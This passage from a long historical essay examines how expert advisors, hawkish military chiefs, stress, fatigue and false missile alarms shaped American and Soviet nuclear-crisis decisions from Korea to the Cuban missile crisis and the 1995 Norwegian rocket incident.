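The records only partly support him. On 31 August 1963, Paul Kattenburg, who ran the government's working group on Vietnam and had studied the country for years, told a meeting of senior officials that the United States would do better to leave honourably. Rusk answered that it would not pull out until the war was won, and according to a memorandum of the meeting, McNamara agreed with Rusk. Kattenburg was soon out of the discussions. He knew a good deal more about Vietnam than the people who dismissed him, though he may not have known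 Ho Chi Minh as Thompson knew Khrushchev. Thompson was uneasy about Vietnam, according to The Foreign Service Journal, but did not actively oppose Johnson's policy.

Experts on Vietnam were scarcer than experts on the Soviet Union, but access to decision-makers mattered at least as much. Thompson and Matlock, both past or future ambassadors, worked for presidents who wanted a way out of a confrontation. Kattenburg was a mid-level official telling his superiors that they were losing.

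### Telling a good reader from a confident one

Research on political forecasting gives leaders little reason to trust experts in general. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported that specialists did little better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders, and worse than simple statistical rules. People who explained events with one big idea were less accurate than people who drew on several and often doubted themselves. The first group did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own speciality, where they knew enough to defend almost any prediction.

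Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong studied a question closer to Kennedy's. In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), they asked experts and novices to predict what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and the experts were confident anyway. But they were judging from written descriptions of conflicts between people they had mostly never met. Both studies provide little evidence about someone like Thompson, who had spent five years talking to the adversary. That experience is the reason to think his knowledge was worth more than the usual expert's.

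To check a trusted specialist's judgment, a leader needs forecasts that can turn out wrong. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 70 per cent gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Thompson's "still a chance" can't be scored because it fits either result. Sherman Kent, whose CIA office wrote the mistaken September estimate on Cuba, had discovered the problem with such vague wording in 1951. His colleagues had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" in an estimate, but when he asked what they meant by it, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

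One forecast proves very little about a specialist's judgment, so someone has to score the specialist's forecasts before a crisis. Thompson's earlier cables would have given Kennedy a mixed record. In 1961 he wrote that he could not exclude a complete break between the Soviet Union and China, and the break came within a few years. He also reported that Khrushchev seemed "deadly serious" about signing a separate treaty with East Germany without an agreement on Berlin, but Khrushchev built the Berlin Wall and never signed a treaty that ended Western rights in the city.

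During a crisis, a leader can still ask the specialist for a numerical estimate, the best rival explanation, and what the adversary would do next if the specialist were wrong. In the American forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, people who frequently revised their estimates tended to be the most accurate, so an advisor who changes position after new information should not lose credit for it. Stern's word "inconsistent" could describe a good or a bad forecaster, depending on what had changed.

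Kennedy did not have to decide whether Thompson was right about Khrushchev, because his private offer protected him if Thompson was wrong. He could not have hedged in the same way if he had bombed an anti-aircraft site and killed its Soviet crew.

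## How often do hawkish advisors and military chiefs get their way?

Before Thompson suggested destroying an anti-aircraft site, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed a much larger attack. On 19 October 1962 they asked Kennedy for a surprise air attack on military targets across Cuba, but he chose a blockade. Historians remember several similar refusals from the early nuclear age, but famous cases are a poor guide to how often hawks prevail. The broadest evidence comes from thousands of ordinary, largely forgotten meetings.

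### Measuring hawks in 2,685 meetings

To test whether hawkish advisors change decisions, Jost and colleagues estimated each person's hawkishness from their biography, so that the measure did not depend on what they argued in the meetings. Cold War surveys of the American foreign policy elite had included 15 questions about the use of force, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. Jost and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict those answers from facts like a person's party, education, decade of birth, and military or diplomatic experience, then applied it to the 1,134 people who spoke in the meetings. They also adjusted for changes in the parties' views, since the Democrats were more hawkish than the Republicans early in the Cold War and more dovish later.

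These scores are rough, because officials with similar careers get similar scores whatever they believed. But the scores predicted what advisors said. In a sample of 425 meetings, advisors at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than advisors at the 20th. Hawks also talked more about threats and violence, and the most hawkish advisors used roughly 75 per cent fewer words about diplomacy than the most dovish.

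The records contain 950 decisions about adversaries. Jost and colleagues classed 702 of them as conflictual, a category that runs from making a threat to using force. They weighted each advisor's hawkishness by how often that person spoke. Their model predicts about one conflictual decision in every eight meetings with the most dovish mix of speakers and about two in every five, more than three times as many, with the most hawkish mix. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, though a sample of eight presidents is too small to settle that.

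Jost and colleagues tested whether presidents were simply choosing like-minded advisors by comparing meetings within the same administration and controlling for the topic. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. For 13 senior posts, the people presidents appointed were not reliably closer to the president's own leanings than the runners-up were. The researchers also compared months instead of meetings, and found that the United States entered more military disputes when its most senior officials were more hawkish. A president could still invite hawks to a particular meeting for reasons these checks would miss, but the results make it hard to believe that advisors only mirror the president.

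The result for crises, which matters more here, is less clear. In the roughly one-third of meetings that took place during international crises, the coefficient linking advisors' hawkishness to the number of conflictual decisions was 0.93, compared with 4.86 at other times. Over the range of hawkishness used for the main result, this means that outside a crisis the most hawkish group would make about six times as many conflictual decisions as the most dovish, but during a crisis only about 1.4 times as many. Jost and colleagues consider this weak evidence that advisors matter less in crises, because the difference disappears when they subtract cooperative decisions from conflictual ones. Still, the threefold effect may not apply to a nuclear crisis.

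The coding also does not distinguish between a blockade and an air strike, the choice that mattered most in October 1962. Both are conflictual, so Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba would count as a success for hawks even though the chiefs had argued against it. The study shows that hawkish advisors push policy in their direction, but not how often a president accepts a particular recommendation.

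### Why hawks may be too persuasive

One explanation for hawks' influence is psychological. Kahneman and Renshon argue in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, common mental errors will make the hawk's arguments "more persuasive than they deserve to be". They list seven biases, including the tendencies to devalue an enemy's offers and to seek risk when facing losses. Kertzer's experiments found both of these in groups as well as individuals.

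Another bias is to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They mostly took the essays at face value, even when they knew the writers had not chosen their side. A leader who makes this mistake will see an enemy's hostile act as proof of a hostile nature. When the enemy does something friendly, the leader tends to make the opposite mistake and assume that circumstances forced it.

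Overconfidence also helps hawks, since a war looks more attractive to a leader who expects to win it. In one simulated conflict, the players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves beforehand. People also dislike giving things up more than they like getting them. In one study, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 for it on average, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. So two governments that each cut their missiles by a tenth may both feel that they lost more than they gained.

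Kahneman and Renshon give the example of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. Israeli hawks argued against returning it because the land would be vital if another war came. That was true, but returning it also made another war less likely. People tend to focus on what would certainly matter in a war and forget that the war may never happen.

There are good objections to this argument. Suspicion is sometimes correct, and Kahneman and Renshon concede that European politicians in the 1930s should have been more suspicious of Hitler. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) reports the commentator Matthew Continetti's objection that doves show the same biases. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Disagreement Case Study*, pointed out that false beliefs can be useful, as when a salesman sells more because he overrates his product. An overconfident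 government might likewise win a confrontation by refusing to back down, but this would be disastrous if both sides were overconfident and had nuclear weapons.

The claim that nearly all biases favour hawks also depends on how content a leader is with the current situation. Fear of loss makes it harder to give up territory, but it should also make a contented government reluctant to gamble on a war. The argument seems strongest once a confrontation has begun and both sides think they are losing something. Kahneman and Renshon admit that they cannot prove a bias caused any particular decision, so their list is best used as a set of errors to look for in the records.

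### Experience and political leverage

Hawks may also win because they can hurt a president politically. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that presidents worry less about voters than about other politicians, officials and officers, and bargain with these insiders to keep their support. At an event on her book *The Insiders' Game*, transcribed by Brookings (2024), she said that democratic leaders are rarely punished for defeats, and that many presidents have fought wars they did not expect to win. *Polarization Might Help Us Start Less Wars*, a post in the commentator's newsletter Everything Is Horrible, summarises her cases as showing that insiders hold a range of views but hawks tend to win.

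On this theory, a president with a dovish reputation should listen most carefully to hawks, because a hawk who supports restraint gives him political cover and a hawk who denounces it makes him look weak. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, adds that an experienced leader is better at checking advisors' claims. She compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials served George H. W. Bush and then his son, George W. Bush. She argues that the father's experience held his advisors' biases in check and the son's inexperience made them worse.

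Jost and colleagues looked for both patterns in the meetings they studied and found neither. Hawks had about as much effect on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones, and on hawkish presidents as on dovish ones. This is evidence against Saunders's argument, but it isn't decisive, because she is interested in how well leaders decide as well as how aggressive they are, and much of the bargaining she describes happens outside meetings. The nuclear cases suggest that both experience and political cover mattered, at least to some presidents.

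### Korea, 1950–51

American military leaders did not push President Harry Truman into the Korean War. When Truman met his advisors on 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned whether the United States should send ground troops. The president sent them five days later, after General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the region, reported that South Korea could not hold without them.

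That autumn, the hawks got their way. MacArthur drove the North Koreans back, and Truman and the chiefs let him cross into North Korea and try to reunite the country by force. China warned that it would intervene if American troops crossed the border between the Koreas, and it did. Kahneman and Renshon blame another of the biases they describe, people's tendency to think their own intentions are obvious. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote as though the Chinese could not have doubted that the advancing army meant them no harm.

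MacArthur then asked to blockade China's coast, bombard its war industry and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. In January 1951 the chiefs told him not to expect a change of policy, although they also drew up a list of similar measures in case the situation worsened. Truman refused to widen the war because he and his advisors feared that doing so would bring in the Soviet Union, divide the allies and leave Europe undefended. After MacArthur campaigned publicly for his plan, Truman dismissed him in April with the chiefs' agreement. Bradley told Congress that fighting China would be "the wrong war, at the wrong place".

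Bradley's support was politically valuable because it let Truman, who was unpopular, answer a famous general with the views of other generals. But the chiefs were still willing to widen the war. That same month they wanted authority to attack air bases in China if the enemy launched a major air assault from them, and Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to Air Force custody in case he needed them.

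### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954 Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. According to a summary in *Pentagon Papers Part V B 3b* (2011), Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Dwight Eisenhower on 24 March that he was "gravely fearful" about the French effort. He thought its failure could lead to the loss of Southeast Asia, and that the United States must be prepared to act "promptly and in force" if France asked.

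A week later Radford asked the four service chiefs whether they should recommend an immediate offer of air support. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief, who had commanded in Korea, recorded his answer in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army* (Ridgway, 1954) as "an emphatic and immediate 'No'". He objected that Radford seemed to be acting on his own authority, and that the chiefs should not volunteer advice on whether to go to war. He also thought the fight for one garrison would not decide the war, and that joining it would increase the risk of a general war.

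The marine commandant also opposed air intervention. Shepherd (1954), in *Memorandum by the Commandant of the United States Marine Corps (Shepherd)*, called it "an unprofitable adventure" because guerrillas offered so little to bomb, though he said he would feel quite differently if he thought it could turn the battle. Only the Air Force chief supported it, on conditions set out in *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)*. Twining (1954) wanted France to accept American command of the air and naval units and American leadership in training troops.

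Eisenhower ruled out ground troops but was open to air strikes if someone could convince him they would work, according to *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu*, a Defense Department history page from the Vietnam War Commemoration. Most of his service chiefs did not believe they would, so he never had to overrule a united military. Leaders in Congress also wanted allies to take part, and Britain declined. The garrison at Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May.

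On 25 March the army's planning staff concluded that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*, the other services criticized the work heatedly, and Ridgway, the army chief, then shelved it with his head of research. Ridgway had in effect removed the option before President Eisenhower, who was reportedly also against it, needed to consider it.

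Ridgway agreed with Radford about the stakes. In a second memorandum, *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Army* (Ridgway, 1954), he described keeping Indochina out of communist hands as a matter of grave concern to the United States and asked how to do it. The chiefs were much less cautious about how to fight the war than about entering it. When they planned in May for possible US entry, they expected to use atomic weapons wherever these would bring a military advantage.

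### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958

In September 1954, China began shelling Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island just off its coast. Radford and most of the chiefs wanted to help defend it and the other offshore islands, if necessary by bombing the mainland. Ridgway dissented again, because he did not think Taiwan's defence depended on the islands. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that attacking China would mean a real war that probably could not stay limited. He signed a defence treaty with Taiwan that left the status of the offshore islands vague.

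Eisenhower restrained his generals but also made nuclear threats himself. In March 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. The navy chief, Admiral Robert Carney, then told reporters that he expected a Chinese attack within weeks and that some officials wanted to destroy China's military power. Eisenhower was furious because he wanted to keep China uncertain about what he would do, and Carney's remarks put pressure on him to fight. China offered talks in April, and the shelling soon stopped.

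China resumed its bombardment of the islands on a larger scale in August 1958. Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that defending them would probably require small atomic bombs on Chinese airfields near the coast and, if those failed, strikes on targets as far away as Shanghai. Eisenhower ordered his forces to begin with conventional weapons and kept the decision to use atomic weapons for himself. He worried about Soviet retaliation and the reaction of other countries. The navy escorted Nationalist supply ships most of the way to Quemoy, and in October China paused the bombardment.

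Morton Halperin's classified history of the crisis, which the whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg made public in full in 2021, describes how General Laurence Kuter, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, tried to shape the president's options. Kuter liked a plan that confined atomic attacks to airfields because he thought its apparent restraint would make it harder for sceptics in Washington to insist on conventional bombs. A limited nuclear plan can therefore make nuclear use more likely than a broader plan would.

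Eisenhower could refuse his military chiefs more easily than most presidents could. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, so an admiral could hardly accuse him of not understanding war. This fits Saunders's argument about experience, although the averages in the meeting records do not show the same pattern.

### The chiefs and Kennedy, 19 October 1962

Kennedy had been a junior naval officer and had recently lost patience with the military. On 30 September, when troops were slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, he complained on tape about officers who boasted of "split-second timing" that "never works out". *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes this remark in its introduction to the transcript of his 45-minute meeting with the chiefs.

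The chiefs had met first, at nine o'clock. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, Taylor warned them that the president was leaning towards a blockade. They agreed to recommend a surprise attack on a wide range of targets, with two hours' notice to the British prime minister, followed by surveillance and a complete blockade. The army, navy and air force chiefs also wanted to invade, while Taylor wanted only to prepare for an invasion.

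Kennedy spoke early in the meeting and at length, which Janis would have advised against. He said if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would probably take West Berlin. He would then have only one answer, "to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative", and the allies would blame the Americans for losing the city over an island Europeans did not care about. A blockade might lead the Soviets to blockade Berlin, but he thought doing nothing would also bring trouble there within months.

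General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, rejected this. He thought the Soviets would leave Berlin alone if Kennedy told them he would fight for it, and he cited the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 as proof that they backed off when someone stood firm. He said a blockade would "lead right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". According to History News Network, everyone there knew Kennedy's father had supported appeasement. LeMay later added that many Americans would think a blockade weak, and told the president, "You're in a pretty bad fix." Kennedy replied that LeMay was in it with him.

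LeMay's comment about public opinion resembles the political leverage Saunders describes. His certainty also illustrates Kahneman and Renshon's warning, since "it will lead right into war" sounds stronger than "it may fail". He was wrong on at least one point, his prediction that the missiles would disappear into the woods during a blockade. Naftali and Zelikow note that they were far too large to hide there.

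The other chiefs reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Admiral George Anderson of the navy said a blockade would bring an immediate confrontation with Soviet ships and leave the missiles in place. General Earle Wheeler of the army called a strike, blockade and invasion the "lowest-risk course of action", because only occupying the island would ensure the missiles were gone. General David Shoup of the marines asked why the United States should attack Cuba over missiles when it had lived for months with a greater threat from Russia itself. But he thought removing the threat would take a large force, which would have to grow with every delay, and replacing Cuba's government would take an invasion.

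Kennedy agreed with much of Shoup's question. He said the missiles added little to the danger, because the Soviets could already destroy American cities or soon would be able to. He also did not believe Khrushchev could let the Americans "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". When Wheeler asked whether he agreed with the chiefs if there was to be military action, Kennedy said yes. He disagreed with them about what would happen after the bombing, a subject in which officers had no special expertise.

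The chiefs kept pressing for an attack. At the National Security Council the next day, McNamara argued that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden blow that might provoke the Soviets into general war. Kennedy then asked Taylor how many missiles an air attack could destroy, and Taylor reported that the chiefs still favoured a strike, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). On 27 October the chiefs recommended a large strike within two days and then an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons for use against a landing. Because of those weapons, the option Wheeler considered the lowest risk was probably the most dangerous one available.

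Anderson and LeMay were right that Kennedy would need more than a blockade. Kennedy predicted that the Soviets would answer an air strike by taking Berlin, but the crisis ended peacefully without an air strike, so his prediction was never tested.

### Are officers more hawkish than civilians?

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* examines 20 decisions about intervention and 10 about escalation (Betts). It finds that officers were often no keener than civilians to enter a war, and sometimes less keen, but wanted to use heavy force quickly once the country was in one. Korea and Dien Bien Phu fit this pattern well. Bradley doubted the commitment of troops to Korea, and most of the service chiefs opposed intervening at Dien Bien Phu, yet in both cases the military planned for the use of atomic weapons if the fighting grew.

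The Taiwan Strait and Cuba fit less well, since most or all of the chiefs wanted to start the fighting. Part of the difference may be which service would have had to do the fighting. Ridgway's army would have supplied most of the troops for a long war in Asia, while air and naval officers could imagine a short campaign. But that does not explain why Wheeler, an army general, wanted to invade Cuba. He and his colleagues seem to have believed that America's advantage there was overwhelming and would shrink if they waited.

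Other research casts doubt on the idea that officers are naturally hawkish. *Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) disputes the old view that military advisors in Cold War crises simply pressed for force while diplomats pressed for talks. It argues that an official's post matters mainly because it shapes the information they provide. Officers may also be more cautious when civilians are in charge. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts. Military rulers have no civilian superior to answer to for a disastrous war, unlike American generals, who answer to the president.

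In these nuclear-era cases, presidents usually refused the largest attack that a senior officer proposed. They accepted smaller steps more readily, but even a step that looked manageable could widen a war, as when the advance into North Korea brought in China. Presidents found it easier to refuse when the officers disagreed with one another, as in 1951 and 1954. In 1962 the chiefs were not divided, and Kennedy relied on civilian advisors instead.

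This record probably makes presidents look more reliable than they were. If one of them had accepted such advice and a full nuclear war with the Soviet Union had followed, there might be no archives and few historians left to study the decision. Survivors would therefore find a history of restraint whether leaders had been wise or only lucky. This bias is smaller for the Asian crises, because plenty of people would have survived to write about a few atomic bombs dropped on Chinese airfields in 1954 or 1958. Eisenhower's refusals are therefore better evidence of restraint than the fact that the world survived October 1962.

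## What do time pressure, stress and fatigue do to the options considered?

On the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his advisors, "We're going to take out these missiles," leaving open only how much else to attack. He sounded much closer to the Joint Chiefs that morning than when he met them on 19 October 1962. By then he had been thinking about the missiles for three days and was leaning towards a blockade. Many scholars think that leaders who are hurried, frightened or exhausted consider fewer options and settle on one too soon. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, often students, who had little at stake.

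### How pressure might narrow a choice

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and control moves to a few people at the top. Both changes push them towards their most practised response, which can be useful against a familiar threat but may be badly wrong for a new one.

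Staw and colleagues based this thesis on earlier studies and collected no new data. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of later work and concluded that the theory is popular but little developed. Researchers still need to establish which threats make people rigid, and under what conditions. Many of them study companies. Amabile and Conti (1999), for example, applied the theory to a firm that was laying off staff.

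Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann put more weight on time. Their 1977 book *Decision Making* describes someone who sees serious risks in every option, hopes a better one exists, and believes there is too little time to find it. This person searches frantically and seizes on whatever seems to offer a way out. Janis and Mann called this state hypervigilance. They thought the same person would search carefully given enough time. They therefore expected moderate stress to help, because people who are not worried have little reason to look for alternatives.

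In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) tested this prediction with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Of four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered was related to stress as the model predicted, and only weakly. These decisions were probably not stressful enough to test what the model predicts about panic.

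The psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stressed people choose before they have seen all the options. In his 1987 experiment, 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer that tracked which answers they looked at. Keinan threatened some students with electric shocks they could avoid and others with shocks they could not, and did not threaten the rest. Both threatened groups more often answered before looking at every alternative, and they looked through the alternatives less systematically. Being able to avoid the shocks made no difference.

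Keinan set no time limit, so time pressure can't explain his results. But his students chose from a complete list of options with one right answer. That is more like a president choosing from a book of prepared war plans than like ExComm, whose members had to think of the options themselves.

In experiments that John Payne and two colleagues published in 1988, people choosing between gambles against a deadline first worked faster, then skipped some of the information, and under the tightest deadlines switched to simpler ways of comparing the gambles. It is harder to say which information a leader would skip. In a 1974 study by Peter Wright, students who had to judge cars quickly gave more weight to the cars' bad points. Stress seems to have the opposite effect. In a review described by the Association for Psychological Science (2012), Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall concluded that people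 attend more to the upsides of a choice after holding a hand in ice water or giving a speech. A hurried president might therefore dwell on the missiles an air strike would miss, while a frightened one might dwell on the missiles it would destroy. These studies give no basis for predicting that pressure makes leaders more hawkish.

Stress can also make it harder to notice that a situation has changed. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* reports an experiment in which people learned which images came with an electric shock. The next day the researchers started pairing shocks with images that had been safe, and stressed participants were slower to adjust. But the effect of stress may depend on whether people feel able to cope. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a threat, which people feel unable to cope with, from a challenge, which is demanding but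 manageable. The experimenters used encouraging or discouraging feedback to create the two states, and people who felt challenged then moved further from their first guesses when estimating numbers than those who felt threatened. If this carries over to governments, a leader who feels able to handle a crisis may revise a first impression more readily than one who feels overwhelmed.

### What losing sleep does

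In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 studies of people who had gone without sleep for a night or two. Sleep loss impaired simple attention the most, such as noticing a light and pressing a button, and had almost no effect on accuracy in reasoning tests.

Sleep loss seems to impair planning and changing plans more than reasoning about written material. In a 1999 study, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne kept ten people awake for 36 hours and had them play a realistic marketing game. The players still did well on a test of critical reasoning about written material, but in the game they repeated moves that had stopped working and had trouble grasping that the situation had changed. Paul Whitney and colleagues found something similar in a 2015 study of 26 adults, half of whom stayed awake for 62 hours. Everyone learned when to respond to a signal and when to hold back. When the experimenters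 then reversed the rule without warning, the sleep-deprived group adapted much worse.

A tired advisor may therefore argue logically for a plan that new information has made outdated, and colleagues could easily miss the problem. But these experiments were small and kept people awake continuously, whereas officials in a long crisis are more likely to sleep badly for several nights. Officials also know their subject far better than volunteers know a marketing game, and they have colleagues who can point out that the facts have changed.

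### Would a faster decision in 1962 have been an air strike?

ExComm had about six days between its first meeting and Kennedy's public announcement, partly because the news did not leak. Several participants thought this time had led to a better decision. Kennedy told television interviewers that December that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. Robert Kennedy wrote much the same in *Thirteen Days*. In the 1980s George Ball recalled that he and some former colleagues had compared memories and agreed that a decision within 48 hours would almost certainly have been the wrong one.

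The president's remark is the best of these because he made it only two months after the crisis, though it also made his own judgment look good. The tapes from the first day support him, since he was treating an attack on the missiles as settled by the end of that morning's meeting. But he didn't have to give an order that morning, and people talk more freely about a strike when they know they can reconsider.

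The recordings give less support to Ball's figure of 48 hours. McNamara had suggested a blockade by the first evening, so the group already had an alternative to an air strike. Late on 18 October, the third day, Kennedy recorded a private summary, noting that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to a blockade. The group would probably have chosen a strike on the first morning, but what it would have chosen on the second evening is much harder to guess.

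The delay also brought new facts. On 18 October photo analysts reported launch sites for longer-range missiles, which meant that a raid would have to hit more targets. Even a calm group would not have known this if it had to decide on 16 October. So participants may be right that they needed the time, even if stress had little to do with why.

By 27 October, exhaustion was a more plausible problem. The group met in the morning, in the afternoon and again at nine at night. Sorensen wrote the following year that he had seen fatigue numb the good sense of normally articulate men, but nobody recorded how much each man had slept. On the tapes, people repeat themselves and return to earlier arguments. This is weak evidence of tiredness, because Gibson found that the group also went over the same options repeatedly in the first week.

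The tired group also kept coming up with ideas. McNamara proposed disarming the Jupiters before attacking Cuba, and Rusk suggested making secrecy a condition of the trade. Kennedy settled that trade with a handful of people, which fits Staw and colleagues' prediction that control moves upward. They also predict a familiar response, but a secret concession that most of his advisors opposed was hardly a familiar one.

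### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A warning of missile attack shrinks the time for a decision from days to minutes. In October 1979 Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at four in the morning. A radar had apparently detected a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom reported this to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

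Most of these warnings never reached a president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers at four command posts first compared what they were seeing. If the threat looked possible, they brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Only the highest level included the president, and nobody had ever convened it. The American system was thus designed to move control upward only if a warning survived the first checks.

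The most famous false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live warning computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a report forwarded in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers elsewhere had noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The conference decided in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time from the first false data until NORAD was confident there was no attack as eight minutes.

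Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. He wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of an event that many officers had seen, and he admitted that fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. Later accounts made the story more dramatic, including the Arms Control Association's, which said that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. NORAD's commander reported in 1980 that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, according to a letter published by the National Security Archive, so the usual explanation that someone loaded the wrong training tape is too simple.

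The best-known embellishment is a telephone call that Brzezinski described and the former CIA director Robert Gates retold in a 1996 memoir. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dated this to 9 November 1979. But that alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and a newspaper report from the time, listed as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), also puts it in the morning.

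The Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980 instead. That date fits better, because a faulty chip began putting random 2s into NORAD's messages at about 2:26 a.m. that night. Yet the National Security Archive quotes Odom as writing to Brzezinski afterwards, "I monitored the call last night", which would be an odd thing to write if he had phoned Brzezinski three times that night. The June alarm certainly happened, but the account of the phone calls comes from Brzezinski's memory, passed on by Gates.

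The false alarms of June 1980 are also the better example of a rehearsed response. Officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, saw two missiles on their screen and then more. They called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

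Fear is not needed to explain this, although it looks like threat rigidity. The duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack, and starting engines was easy to reverse. The Air Force afterward changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's figures with those directly from the sensors.

These officers had far more practice than Keinan's students. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, all of which turned out to be false alarms or harmless launches. Doubting the screen had also become a familiar response for them. A president who joined the highest-level conference would have lacked that experience, so the laboratory findings may apply better to the president than to the officers who had already checked the warning.

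### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to talk to his generals and follow the rocket's path. In one American account included in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch, and his senior officers probably told him that he had to. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

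Others who know the Russian system doubt most of this. The former diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but was over within minutes, and reportedly never got to the crews at the missile bases. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks the alert probably stopped at the early-warning command and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. He adds that Russia's system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile. PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* found little, if any, hard evidence of the "dead hand" that some Western writers feared would fire automatically on warning.

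Yeltsin made his statement at the time, but he had a motive to exaggerate. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested that same week that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* says the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command, a less sceptical account than Podvig gave in his later interview. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot say whether Yeltsin's officers ever presented a launch to him as an option.

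## What happens when the leader faces few equals, as under Khrushchev and Putin?

Russia has never published what Yeltsin's officers told him in 1995, but its archives have released notes from the October 1962 meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership body under Khrushchev. Vladimir Malin, head of the Communist Party's General Department, took most of them. Thomas Blanton, writing for the Cold War International History Project, calls them about as close to the ExComm tapes as outsiders are likely to get. They are much less detailed than the tapes, however. Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov (2022) describe them in *After Khrushchev* as preliminary working notes. Malin mostly recorded decisions and Khrushchev's remarks, and for other speakers he often wrote only a name, so a colleague who argued with Khrushchev may appear to have said nothing.

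In principle the Presidium could outvote its chairman. In 1957 a majority of its members tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee, won, and drove out his main opponents. By 1962 most members had risen with his help. The main exception was Anastas Mikoyan, his deputy in the government, who had belonged to the leadership since the 1920s.

### The decision to send missiles

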